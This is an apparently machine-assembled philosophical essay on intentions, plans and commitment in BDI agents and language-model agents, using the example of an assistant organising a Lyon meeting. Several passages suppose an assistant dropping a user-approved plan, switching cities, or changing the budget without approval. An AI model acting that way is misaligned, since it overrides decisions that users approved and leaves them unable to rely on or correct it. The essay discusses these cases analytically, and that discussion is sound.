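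PGOAL(x, p, q) ≡ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL[ BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q) ; GOAL(x, ◇p) ]

BEL stands for what the agent believes and GOAL for what it wants. The formula ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, and □¬p means that p will never be true. The agent must believe p is not yet true and want it to become true. It must also keep wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that its reason q no longer holds.

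Leask's rover illustrates the first two conditions. While the rover is backing up to the collection bin, its wheels slip and one of the rocks falls in by accident. The rover should give up its intention to deposit that rock, because the rock is already in the bin. Earlier, the interesting rock turned out to be the tip of a boulder too large for the rover to collect, so the rover should also give up its intention to collect it. The third condition would apply if the rover were collecting samples only because a laboratory wanted them, and it learned that the laboratory had closed.

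An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it. By this definition, if the rock falls in by accident, the rover gets the result it wanted but doesn't carry out its intention.

In the 1988 design, Rosie can drop a plan that is still achievable and useful because a better option has turned up. The definition is stricter on this point, since a better option is not among the three conditions for dropping a persistent goal, unless the reason q covers it. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it would be better to give goals changing priorities and let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

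The theory also has trouble with partial plans. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, discuss several objections by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. One is that an agent that does not know in advance every action leading to its goal cannot fulfil its intention, even if it achieves the result. Under the theory's definition of intention, an assistant that had not yet chosen the trains could not properly intend to bring people to Lyon by train. Another objection is that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, such as swing an axe, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe it has not yet done the action, and after the first swing it believes it has.

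Creel and colleagues answer the first objection by tying each action to an expected outcome, such as a deeper cut from each stroke of the axe. They answer the second by distinguishing weak intentions from strong ones. An agent has a weak, future-directed intention when it is committed to achieving something, whether or not it knows how. It has a strong intention when it also believes it has a sure way of achieving it now. A partial plan can then consist largely of weak intentions that become strong as the time to act approaches.

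### What BDI systems kept

Researchers call a broad family of theories and programs "belief-desire-intention", or BDI, after their three components. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave the family one of its main logics. Their *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) treats intention as a separate attitude, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined it in terms of beliefs and goals. This lets Rao and Georgeff describe agents that differ in when they give up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up an intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while it still has the corresponding goal.

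An agent can combine these strategies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means. The user in the Lyon case would probably prefer an assistant closer to the reverse, one that holds on to the meeting and the budget but readily switches caterers.

Researchers built working systems while the logic was being developed. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) had already described a mobile robot with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, became the best-known programming environment of this kind, and engineers used BDI systems to diagnose faults on the space shuttle and control factory processes. Rao and Georgeff (1995) made simplifying assumptions and gave up some of their logic's expressive power to get a practical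 program. They describe OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was then being tested at Sydney airport.

Agents written in BDI programming languages fill in their plans as they carry them out. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* explains that each step in a plan is either a basic action or a subgoal. When the agent reaches a subgoal, it selects a sub-plan to achieve it and adds that sub-plan to the intention. A BDI version of the Lyon plan might contain the action "announce the week" followed by the subgoal "rent a venue", and the agent would choose how to rent one only when it reached that step.

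The agent usually chooses from recipes that a programmer has written. According to *Planning in BDI Agents*, designers of BDI agent languages long avoided having agents work out new plans from scratch because of the computation required, although researchers returned to the idea as planning algorithms improved. An agent with no suitable recipe for a subgoal therefore cannot achieve it unless it has a planner.

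Few of these systems adopted the whole 1988 design. Pollack stresses that a PRS program can have beliefs, desires and intentions without using its intentions to filter options, because its designer decides how the three interact. Cariani observes that much of the later BDI work also dropped the filter override, and Michael Wooldridge's textbook explicitly leaves it out. Leask describes a broader gap between theories that define rational revision but are hard to run and languages that run well but provide little account of rationality. His own model compares the possible ways of carrying out an agent's plans, and a bounded version samples some of them when there are too many to consider.

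Machine learning has renewed interest in these designs. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey systems in which learned models take over one or more parts of the BDI cycle. For example, a language model might interpret what the agent observes or help generate its goals. Many agents built around language models don't use BDI terms, but Agiollo and Omicini think some still fit the framework. An agent that keeps a written description of its surroundings, for instance, has something like a store of beliefs. They worry about a tendency to treat such concepts as unnecessary, which they think makes intelligent systems harder to engineer well.

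In their account of the BDI cycle, the filter turns desires into intentions by checking which ones are achievable given the agent's beliefs, whereas the 1988 filter of Bratman and colleagues checks options against plans the agent has already adopted. A system that checks only achievability could book an available hotel for a week when it had already arranged to be elsewhere.

### One agent with one set of plans

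In the 1988 design, the agent that adopts a plan also fills it in and decides whether to reopen it. Someone has assigned Rosie to fix the display, but Rosie came up with the plan to replace the tube. When turning up the contrast solves the problem, Rosie can drop the replacement without asking anyone. If a customer had approved a new tube, Rosie would store the same intention, with no record of the approval.

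The filter has a similar limit, because it compares options only with the agent's own plans and beliefs. If the user in the Lyon case has a board meeting in Paris on 10 March and hasn't told the assistant, a team meeting on 9 and 10 March would pass the filter, because none of the assistant's plans or beliefs conflict with those dates. The user would then have to be in two cities at once, even though the filter had worked correctly.

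Who controls the override matters even more. If cheap flights to Lisbon triggered it, the assistant would weigh Lisbon against Lyon using its own beliefs and whatever it has in place of desires, and could drop Lyon even though the user had approved it. Bratman and colleagues leave it to the robot's designer to set the override. They suggest that the agent might eventually adjust it, raising the threshold if it wastes too much time on reconsideration and lowering it if it misses too many opportunities. They give no role to a person who has approved the plan.

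Cohen and Levesque's theory comes closer to providing one. It allows one agent's intentions to depend on its beliefs about another agent's intentions, which gives a preliminary account of commitments between agents. The assistant could adopt the Lyon meeting as a persistent goal, where the reason q is that the user still wants it. It would then be free to drop the goal as soon as it believed the user had changed their mind, even if that belief was false.

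## Can a language-model agent hold a plan?

A language model has no identifiable store for adopted plans, as the 1988 design does. It takes in a text, called its context, and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An ordinary program, called the control program, turns the model into an agent by running the commands the model writes, adding the results to the context and calling the model again. If the assistant in the Lyon case holds a plan, the plan might be a state inside the model, the text in its context or in a file, or something that belongs only to the whole system of model, file and control program.

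Some philosophers doubt that language models can have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because meaning requires kinds of intentions that models can't plausibly have. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about what these models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which more experiments may not resolve.

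Some philosophers hold that an intention is just a complex of beliefs and desires. Cariani argues that this matters little to someone building an artificial agent, because intentions are worth singling out if they and mere desires do different jobs in the design. In Bratman's theory, a plan requires the agent to work out how to carry it out, rules out incompatible options and resists reconsideration. A user who wants to rely on the assistant can therefore ask the narrower question of which parts of it, if any, do these jobs.

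### States inside the model

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for intentions among the internal states of language models. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he describes five marks of an intention. An intention directs behaviour instead of describing the world, can concern the distant future, and can be abstract enough to leave details open. It also involves commitment and takes part in planning by constraining other intentions.

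One of his candidates is the "function vector". A model that reads the pairs rich–poor, young–old and big–small, followed by "up", will tend to answer "down". Researchers extracted a pattern of internal activity from such runs. The pattern seems to represent the task of finding opposites, and when they inserted it while the model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare". Like a partial plan, the pattern is abstract, since it leaves open which word the model will produce.

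His other candidate comes from researchers at Anthropic, who traced how Claude writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line. The representation made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and shaped the words leading up to it. This looks something like a problem of means, because the end is set and the model has to find a sensible way to reach it.

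The evidence that such states rule out options is weaker. Representations of "habit" and "grab it" were active at the same time as "rabbit", and all of them influenced the words that followed. The model then assigned a probability to each possible last word, and the software drew one at random according to those probabilities. Williams illustrates this by suggesting that ten runs might produce "rabbit" seven times and other rhymes the rest. He concludes that these states bias the outcome without settling it, and regards commitment as the mark they fit least well. A traveller whose plans for Boston and Chicago competed in this way would not yet have decided where to go.

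Williams calls the overall result mixed in his paper's abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which he co-wrote, is more favourable and argues that three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in at least some generative models.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) question his verdict on commitment. They point out that people also keep a Plan B in mind, and that it affects how they carry out Plan A. For example, someone who might have to move the Lyon meeting online would look for a venue with a good internet connection. The objection shows that commitment is compatible with having several active alternatives. But the person with a Plan B has settled on Plan A and switches to Plan B if something goes wrong, whereas a random draw can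 be enough to change Claude's rhyme.

It is also unclear how long such states last. According to Friedman and Duede, the evidence shows representations of content at least ten tokens ahead, but the Lyon plan has to last three months. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some models can recall their earlier intentions and use them to tell their own output from text that someone else inserted. This suggests a trace of the intention can remain after the model has written the text. But if the user clears the conversation, the model has to start again from whatever text remains.

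### The text of the plan

The random draw that makes Claude's rhyme look uncommitted also settles choices. Before the assistant writes its proposal, it may give some probability to Lyon and some to Lisbon. Once it has written "Lyon", its later steps start from a text containing that word, even though no internal state had settled the choice beforehand.

A written plan is also stable in a simple sense, because it doesn't change until someone edits it. But on its own it doesn't lead anyone to work out the missing steps or reject conflicting options. The same four lines would have no effect on a meeting if they sat in a folder that nobody opened. A file can also contain two incompatible lines, and nothing goes wrong until someone tries to act on both.

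A traveller who forgets everything overnight could keep a plan in a notebook. On Monday he writes "Boston, 12 May". On Tuesday he reads this, treats the destination as settled and looks for a flight. The notebook preserves his plan only because he reads it each morning and doesn't reconsider where to go. If he treated the entry as a suggestion, he would not have a plan, even though the words were the same.

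The assistant depends on its files in much the same way, and its reading of them may vary. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and others have observed that small changes in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour. "Bring people by train" and "Train travel preferred" might lead the assistant to different bookings even if the user meant the same thing by both.

### The whole system

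The model and the control program can each perform some of a plan's functions. Suppose the program includes the four approved lines in the context at every step, along with a list of what is still undecided. An entry such as "venue: undecided" then prompts the model to search for a venue. The program also blocks any venue payment above 6,000 euros, whatever the model proposes, and so acts as a compatibility filter for that line. Code can't as easily check for every breach of "bring people by train", so the system may have to rely on the model to reject a flight.

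The program can also help keep the plan from being reopened by protecting its text, for instance by letting only the user edit the file. But if the model can still book flights, the system can abandon the plan without changing the file.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and find the evidence inconclusive. They take agents seriously as a new kind of evidence. Coding agents break an objective into subgoals, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. They often write out a plan as a list and then follow it, though how closely they follow it has to be measured. An interpretationist, who thinks a system has such states if they best explain its behaviour, would count this as evidence of intentions. A representationalist also requires internal states that play the right causal role.

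One of Goldstein and Levinstein's reasons for caution is that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt. This may matter for whether the agent has desires of its own, but it doesn't prevent the agent from holding a plan. Rosie, the repair robot, also worked on a task someone had assigned.

Another difficulty is that each session starts without any memory of earlier ones. That would be a serious problem if the plan were a state inside the model, but the plan can be saved in a file that the control program loads in later sessions. They also note that an agent's behaviour reflects its original training, later fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions, with no clear ranking among them. If the developer has told the assistant to minimise costs and flights turn out cheaper than trains, the assistant may abandon the approved plan to travel by train.

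They worry most about instability, and suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each session creates a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or perhaps a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied behaviour. The first reply makes it harder to say which agent holds the Lyon plan. If one agent wrote it in December and another books the venue in February, neither holds it throughout. We might then say that the system holds the plan while a series of agents carry it out, much as an office can keep to a plan when its staff change. The second reply is no more reassuring, since an agent whose only stable goal was to please the user might drop Lyon whenever it expected the user to prefer another city.

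There is some evidence of stability in a simple setting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested an agent that had to reach a goal on a two-dimensional grid, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The agent's performance depended on the task's difficulty, and held up when the researchers changed the grid in ways that kept the difficulty the same. But an agent could achieve this by working out each move afresh, so the result doesn't show that it was keeping to a plan.

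### Inferring an intention from behaviour

An outside observer may be able to see only the system's behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that such an observer can test. Roughly, an agent intends its action to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

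Suppose the assistant can either rent a hall or do nothing. It values having a hall at 10 and the work of renting one at −1, so renting scores 9 and doing nothing scores 0. If there were going to be a hall anyway, doing nothing would score 10, which is at least as good as renting. The assistant therefore rents in order to have a hall. Renting also puts the user on the venue's mailing list. If the user were going to be on the list anyway, doing nothing would still score 0, so the assistant doesn't intend this side effect.

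The full definition applies to a policy π, a rule that selects an action for each situation the agent may face. It compares π with an alternative policy π′:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π]

U is the agent's utility, and E denotes expected value. Y is a set of outcomes, and W specifies, for each outcome, the circumstances in which the comparison holds it fixed. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if the inequality holds and would fail for any smaller Y or W. Without this last condition, the mailing list would count as intended, because the pair "hall and mailing list" also satisfies the inequality.

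An observer can't usually inspect an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They apply it to earlier experiments with a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the program, it still carried on to the end, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin.

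They also tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change is evidence that its first answer was aimed at getting the user to seek help.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user claimed to know already how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the user's claim also named the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that this may have changed what the model took the text to be, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm, so the refusal may not show an intention to teach.

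A similar test would work on the Lyon assistant. If the user mentions that a partner company has lent them a hall and the assistant stops looking for venues, it was probably looking in order to get a hall, as a means to carrying out the plan.

A test based on Ward and colleagues' definition of intention would tell us less about commitment. They distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future, and their definition covers a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a policy that governs many later actions, but the definition doesn't cover whether the agent might later reconsider it. If the assistant has adopted the Lyon plan but not yet acted on it, there is no action to test. If it works on Lyon on Monday and Lisbon on Tuesday, it may still have a clear intention in everything it does. To test for commitment, the user would need to offer it a slightly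 better city and see whether it kept to the plan.

### The challenge from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, challenges Bratman's account using reinforcement learning, a theory of how agents learn the value of actions from their outcomes. In the model-based version, an agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It plans by simulating sequences of actions and calculating what it can expect from each.

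The abstract identifies planning with this kind of simulation and draws two conclusions. The first is that if planning is a form of deliberation, an intention can at best be formed during planning, whereas Bratman held that an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. The second is that the agent selects means and ends simultaneously, because a simulation evaluates an end together with the steps that might lead to it. Bratman held that reasoning turns from ends to means once an intention is formed.

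Suppose a meeting in Lyon is worth 10 if the assistant finds a venue and nothing if it doesn't, while a meeting in Lisbon is certain to go ahead and is worth 8. With a 90 per cent chance of finding a venue, Lyon has an expected value of 9 and is the better choice. With a 70 per cent chance, its expected value falls to 7 and Lisbon is better. The choice of city therefore depends on how likely the assistant is to be able to carry it out. Experiments on choices made in several stages often find this kind of sensitivity. The general approach is well established. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes search through a tree of possible decisions as the main computational framework for modelling how people plan.

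The critique is convincing about how agents choose their ends, but Bratman can accept much of it. He can agree, for example, that a sensible user checks the trains before deciding on Lyon. His more important claim is that after the decision, simulating ways to hold a meeting in Lyon differs from comparing Lyon with Lisbon again at every step, even if all planning is simulation.

The experiments, as the abstract describes them, show that people look ahead when they make the first choice, but not whether they remain willing to reconsider it afterwards. A further experiment could test this by making the rejected option slightly more valuable before the second stage and seeing whether people reconsider.

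Reinforcement learning also has something like a partial plan, the "option" mentioned in the abstract. An option groups fine-grained movements, such as those involved in picking up a drink, into a single choice. In the standard theory, it includes a rule for when to stop. An agent that follows an option until that rule applies has, for the time being, settled what it is doing.

The challenge is strongest when simulation takes little compute. Even then, a designer might make the assistant stable by counting the trouble a change would cause. If moving the meeting counts as 3 units of trouble and Lisbon's advantage is 2, the assistant stays with Lyon. If fares fall and the advantage rises to 4, it switches to Lisbon. This may be enough stability for someone planning their own trip, but it doesn't take the user's approval into account.

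### What a system needs before approval can bind it

An approval binds a system in the functional sense if it changes how the system makes later choices. If the user had replaced Lyon with Lille before approving the plan, the assistant should now be looking for venues in Lille. If the user had rejected the plan, the assistant should be booking nothing. An assistant that would have made the same bookings in either case isn't bound by the approval, even if its bookings happen to match the plan.

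The approved plan also has to be available whenever the system makes a relevant choice, including after the user clears the conversation or starts a new session. The system has to notice gaps in the plan early enough to fill them. A language model does nothing between calls, so if the cheap train tickets sell out on Friday, the control program must call the model before then. Before the system acts, the model or the program must also check each proposed action against the plan.

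A system could meet these conditions without having any single internal state that counts as the plan, and without being committed in a fuller sense. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that commitment to a norm takes more than a disposition to comply with it. An agent must also, at a minimum, be ready to criticise itself or accept criticism. Compliance without such a commitment is "mere conformance". Conformance may be enough to get the Lyon meeting booked within budget, but it doesn't show whether the assistant can owe the user anything.

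Finally, the system has to keep track of which decisions the user approved. Suppose the assistant chooses a caterer and adds the name to the plan file in the same format as the user's budget. If the caterer becomes too expensive, the assistant should be free to find another, but it shouldn't raise the budget without the user's approval. Unless the file or the control program records where each line came from, the assistant may later mistake the budget for its own choice, or the caterer for the user's requirement.

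## What does another person's approval add to the commitment?

An assistant could keep the approved Lyon plan on file, check every booking against it, and still owe the user nothing. Whether either owes the other anything depends on what kind of act the approval was. Philosophers and computer scientists have described several possible relations between someone who accepts a plan and someone who fills in its details. These relations differ in who may call the plan off and who has to help.

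Suppose something goes wrong a week after the approval. The user might lose interest and want to cancel. The assistant might rent a hall and then stop work before booking any trains. Or the assistant might need to know whether the 10,000 euros should cover hotel rooms, but get no reply from the user.

### Permission

On the simplest reading, approval only removes a restriction. The assistant could not book anything until the user approved the plan. This reading fits coding agents in which approval also unlocks editing, and it requires no assumptions about the assistant's mind.

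Permission can still limit the assistant. The user approved a venue in Lyon at up to 6,000 euros, so the assistant still may not rent a hall in Lille or a more expensive one in Lyon. A defender of this reading can also agree that the assistant has a job to do. That job comes from the user's request to organise a meeting, which was made before there was any plan. The approval only settles how the assistant may do it.

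Giving permission also commits the user. In a footnote to *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi write that one agent entitles another to pursue a task when both know that the first is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. A user who has approved the Lyon plan may still cancel it, but has to tell the assistant. They can't let the assistant rent a hall and then object to the rental.

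On this reading, either side may stop at any time, and neither has to help the other. A user who ignores the question about hotel rooms has not taken back any permission.

The weakness of treating approval as permission is that permission doesn't require anyone to finish. Someone with permission to cross a field need not cross it. Suppose the assistant announces the week to all 20 people, then drops the Lyon plan and proposes Lisbon instead. It has done nothing it lacked permission to do, and the user's original request for a meeting didn't mention Lyon. VS Code's option to approve a plan without executing it is also hard to explain as permission, because it removes no restriction yet seems to settle something.

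### Shared intention

Bratman's basic theory has one planner. To extend it to two, Bratman asks how two people's individual plans would have to be related for them to intend something together. His example is a pair of friends who intend to travel to Boston together, and he gives five conditions, which he calls building blocks:

- Each friend intends that they travel to Boston together. "Together" here means no more than that both make the trip, perhaps on the same plane, so the condition doesn't assume the cooperation it is meant to explain.
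- Each intends that they go partly by way of the other's intention to go. Someone who planned to bring his friend by throwing her in the trunk of the car would not meet this condition.
- Each intends that they go by way of sub-plans that mesh, meaning that both can carry out their sub-plans together, and that each responds to what the other does.
- Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
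- All of this is largely out in the open, so that each can know it about the other.

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for a shared intention, but leaves open whether people can share one in other ways. The friends may have different reasons for going.

In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) relates David Velleman's objection that nobody can intend what two people will do. An intention settles a matter, and neither friend can settle whether both of them go. Bratman's answer relies on the fourth condition. Each friend knows that the other will keep to the trip as long as she does, so she can be confident that if she intends the trip, both of them will make it.

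Bratman's norms for individual plans then apply to what each friend intends. Suppose one of them can't manage her luggage, and the other knows that she won't get there without help. If he intends that they travel together but doesn't help her, he is incoherent in the same way as a lone traveller who intends to make the trip but won't buy a ticket.

Bratman denies that he has necessarily wronged her as well. Friends often make promises or encourage each other to rely on them, and then they usually have obligations, but these need their own moral justification. Two people can share an intention to torture someone, and one person can coerce or deceive another into a shared intention. Bratman also imagines two readers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, who insist from the start that neither will owe the other anything. They could still play in a string quartet, each fitting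 their part to the other's because each intends that they play the piece together.

If approval creates a shared intention, the user and the assistant each intend that the two of them arrange the meeting. It may be enough for this that the assistant holds the plan in the functional sense. The user is incoherent if they intend the meeting but withhold an answer about hotel rooms that they know the assistant needs to continue. The assistant is incoherent if it stops after renting the hall while still intending that the meeting take place. Either may give up the plan, subject to the norm of stability, without wronging the other. This reading explains why both should help without assuming that either has an obligation to the other.

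### Partial shared plans

Bratman's account leaves open what two partners must have settled before they count as having a plan. The computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus answered this in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996) with SharedPlans, a model that specifies how artificial agents collaborate. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together.

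A group has a collaborative plan when three conditions hold. The members must agree on a recipe for the task. Each must intend that the group do the task and that the others succeed in their parts. Each part must also have a plan, held by one member or by several together. The plan is partial if any of this is incomplete. For example, Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without having a recipe, or she and Dan may not have decided who will do one of the steps in making the dessert.

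Kate can have a partial plan to make mushroom puffs without knowing how to make them, but she needs some way of finding out, such as looking in a cookbook or calling her mother. She also needs a plan for filling in the partial one. Grosz and Kraus explain that this second plan must be complete, because otherwise she would need another plan for completing it, and so on without end. By this standard, an assistant whose plan includes "rent a venue" but which has no way of looking for venues does not yet intend to rent one.

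Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending to do something from intending that something be so. If Kate intends to make the appetizer, she is committed to working out how and then doing it. If she also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, she needn't work out how to make it, but she can't knowingly adopt plans that would stop him, and she has reason to help if he gets stuck. If spinach squares need the only lasagna pan, she can't intend to make them once she knows that Dan is using it.

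This distinction fits the approver's position. A user who has approved the Lyon plan doesn't search for halls, since that is now the assistant's job. But they intend that the assistant be able to rent one, and spending the 6,000 euros on something else would be inconsistent with that intention.

Like Bratman's norm of consistency, this rule covers only conflicts that an agent knows about. The assistant doesn't break the rule if it picks the day of a board meeting in Paris that the user hasn't mentioned, and the user doesn't break it until they hear which days the assistant has chosen. Under this model, collaborators therefore have a reason to tell each other about conflicts they notice.

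### Joint commitment

Someone who relies on a partner usually expects more than rationality. In *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, Roth (2004) uses an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Jack and Sue are out for a walk, and Jack goes too fast for her. A passer-by could criticise Jack, but Sue is in a special position to complain, and her complaint is part of what they are doing together. Roth calls Jack's commitment to Sue "contralateral", a word he prefers to "obligation".

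Roth explains such commitments by arguing that a person can act directly on a partner's intention, much as people act on their own intentions. An assistant would do something similar if it accepted the user's choice of Lyon and looked for halls there without reconsidering it.

Gilbert's own view is stronger. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together when José stops. Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him if he doesn't, and in this sense he owes it to her to continue. Unless they have some special understanding, he can't drop out without fault just by announcing that he is going home; he needs her agreement.

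Gilbert explains this by saying that Marta and José have a joint commitment. Gilbert's 2015 lecture *Joint Commitment* compares it with a personal decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake by the standard of her own decision, but she could have changed her mind without asking anyone.

People make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness for it and both know this. It is enough for one to say "Shall we dance?" and the other to reply "Yes! Let's". Because they made the commitment together, they can only end it together. Gilbert thinks being co-authors of the commitment gives each the standing to demand that the other comply. The obligation to comply isn't a moral one, since two people who have agreed to do something wrong owe each other their parts in Gilbert's sense, even though morally they ought not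 to carry them out.

Approving a plan looks a lot like such an exchange. The assistant proposes the Lyon plan and the user clicks "approve". If this exchange creates a joint commitment, that commitment explains why the user can say "you were supposed to book the trains", while a colleague who happened to read the plan can only point out that nobody has booked them.

The account also doesn't depend on private aims. Marta and José still have the collective goal of getting to the bank even if each secretly hopes to give up halfway. This could be an advantage with an assistant whose internal goals nobody can read. But it means that the commitment is no evidence of what the assistant will do. Gilbert argues that a collective goal is enough to explain why a person carries on, partly because they know the others may rebuke them. Software may not respond to rebukes this way.

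On the default version of this reading, the user can't cancel the Lyon plan without the assistant's agreement, and the assistant could rebuke a user who ignored its questions. Few users would accept that. Gilbert can reply that the parties may have an understanding that changes the default. When Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along talking, both understand that they will continue only as long as it suits them both. Couples can also let one person choose for both, as when Jane tells her husband, "You decide where we go", and he agrees. Similarly, everyone who uses an assistant may understand that the user can end the arrangement at any time. This saves the account, but the background understanding, rather than the exchange of proposal and approval, then explains why the user may leave and the assistant may not.

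Gilbert also considers artificial agents in a thought experiment in *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, her reply to Bratman. A woman called Dee wants to buy human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. One firm builds them to Bratman's design, but Dee worries that such a creature could change its mind and quit halfway up the steps, and that even a moral sense wouldn't guarantee that it stayed. She chooses a second firm's creatures, which can make joint commitments. None of them can withdraw from a joint commitment alone, and each owes it to the others to help any that fall behind.

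Dee decides what the creatures will commit themselves to, but the creatures keep one another in line with rebukes. Gilbert describes Dee as their owner, not as one of the parties. Suppose the Lyon assistant assigns the trains to one program and the venue to another. Building the programs so that each owed the other its part might make them more reliable, but it would not show that either owed the user anything.

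### Authority

Shapiro thinks that accounts like Bratman's and Gilbert's leave out two common features of working life. Some people have authority over others, and many people who work on a project don't care whether it succeeds.

His example of authority is a group of friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia. On an earlier trip, they failed to coordinate during storms and wasted time because nobody minded much whether they stopped in Maine. This time they appoint a captain. The captain can still persuade and bargain, but can also give orders, and the crew must then revise their sub-plans to fit them.

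In Shapiro's analysis, one person has authority over another in an activity when their intentions fit together as those of a captain and crew do. The captain intends that the crew adopt the content of her orders as sub-plans and adjust their other sub-plans to mesh with them. The crew intend to do this, and everyone knows that they all have these intentions. A crew member who then ignores an order acts against his own intention to defer, which he can't rationally drop without a good enough reason. Shapiro doesn't conclude that the crew member ought to obey all things considered, since the captain may be foolish or the voyage criminal.

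In the Lyon case, the assistant wrote the plan and the user only accepted it. The user's authority can still explain what the approval adds. If a crew member suggests a course and the captain says "do that", the crew should then treat the suggestion as an order. The user can also change or withdraw the order later without asking the assistant. The assistant has no such power, and it can't simply stop once it has rented the hall.

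Help is also unequal, since the crew follow orders while the captain watches them and makes sure everyone's sub-plans fit together. On this reading, the user should answer the question about hotel rooms because only they can decide how much the budget has to cover.

Shapiro's other main example is about people who don't care whether the job gets done. Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them, and has Baker scrape the old paint off his house while Charlie applies the new. When Charlie says he is quitting, Baker doesn't mind, because Baker will get his money anyway. Shapiro holds that if Charlie stays after all, they will have painted the house together, even though neither intended that they paint it. They shared a plan that Abel had designed for them, and each accepted it, which included letting the other do his part.

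Shapiro writes that where a shared plan leaves matters open, the participants may have to design sub-plans of their own, which become part of the shared plan only if the others accept them. If the approved plan doesn't name a caterer and the assistant chooses one, that choice belongs to the assistant's own sub-plan, so the user can object to it without reopening anything they approved.

Baker's case also shows why authority may not be enough. An assistant like him would still book the caterer after learning that a rail strike would keep everybody away from Lyon. Shapiro notes that people who don't care about the outcome usually need detailed guidance, and the Lyon plan has only four lines. He also points out that if Abel had agreed to pay only for a finished house, Baker and Charlie would have been committed to getting it painted. Likewise, a user who wants the assistant to cope with surprises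 has to give it the goal of making the meeting happen, as well as a list of bookings.

### Delegation

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, a client delegates when it needs or wants another agent, the contractor, to do something and includes that action in its own plan. In the weakest case, the contractor doesn't know that the client is relying on it. For example, if a colleague is going to reserve a block of train seats anyway, the user can count on those seats.

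Strict delegation, or a contract, requires an agreement. Both parties must know that the client wants the result, believes the contractor can and will achieve it in time, and doesn't mean to do the job itself. They must also know that the contractor intends to achieve it for the client and is "socially committed" to the client to do so.

A delegation is closed if the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only has to execute it. "Buy 20 tickets for the 7.04 train on 9 March" would be closed, or nearly so, since Falcone and Castelfranchi think that even a simple action leaves an autonomous agent something to monitor and adjust. A delegation is open if the client specifies only a result or an abstract action and the contractor has to work out how to do it, as in "Rent a venue for at most 6,000 euros". The client may also let the contractor decide when to act, or whether to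 act at all, as in "book more seats if it becomes necessary".

They argue that clients delegate openly not only for convenience but also because they often don't know enough about local and changing conditions to specify the task. As a result, the contractor may not know the client's wider plan, the client may not know how the contractor is carrying out its part, and nobody knows the whole plan. This describes the Lyon case better than a shared plan in which both parties believe in the same recipe.

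Open delegation also raises the question of who checks the work. The client can check it, leave the checking to the contractor, ask a third party, or have no check at all. The user's approval of the Lyon plan doesn't settle which of these the user has chosen.

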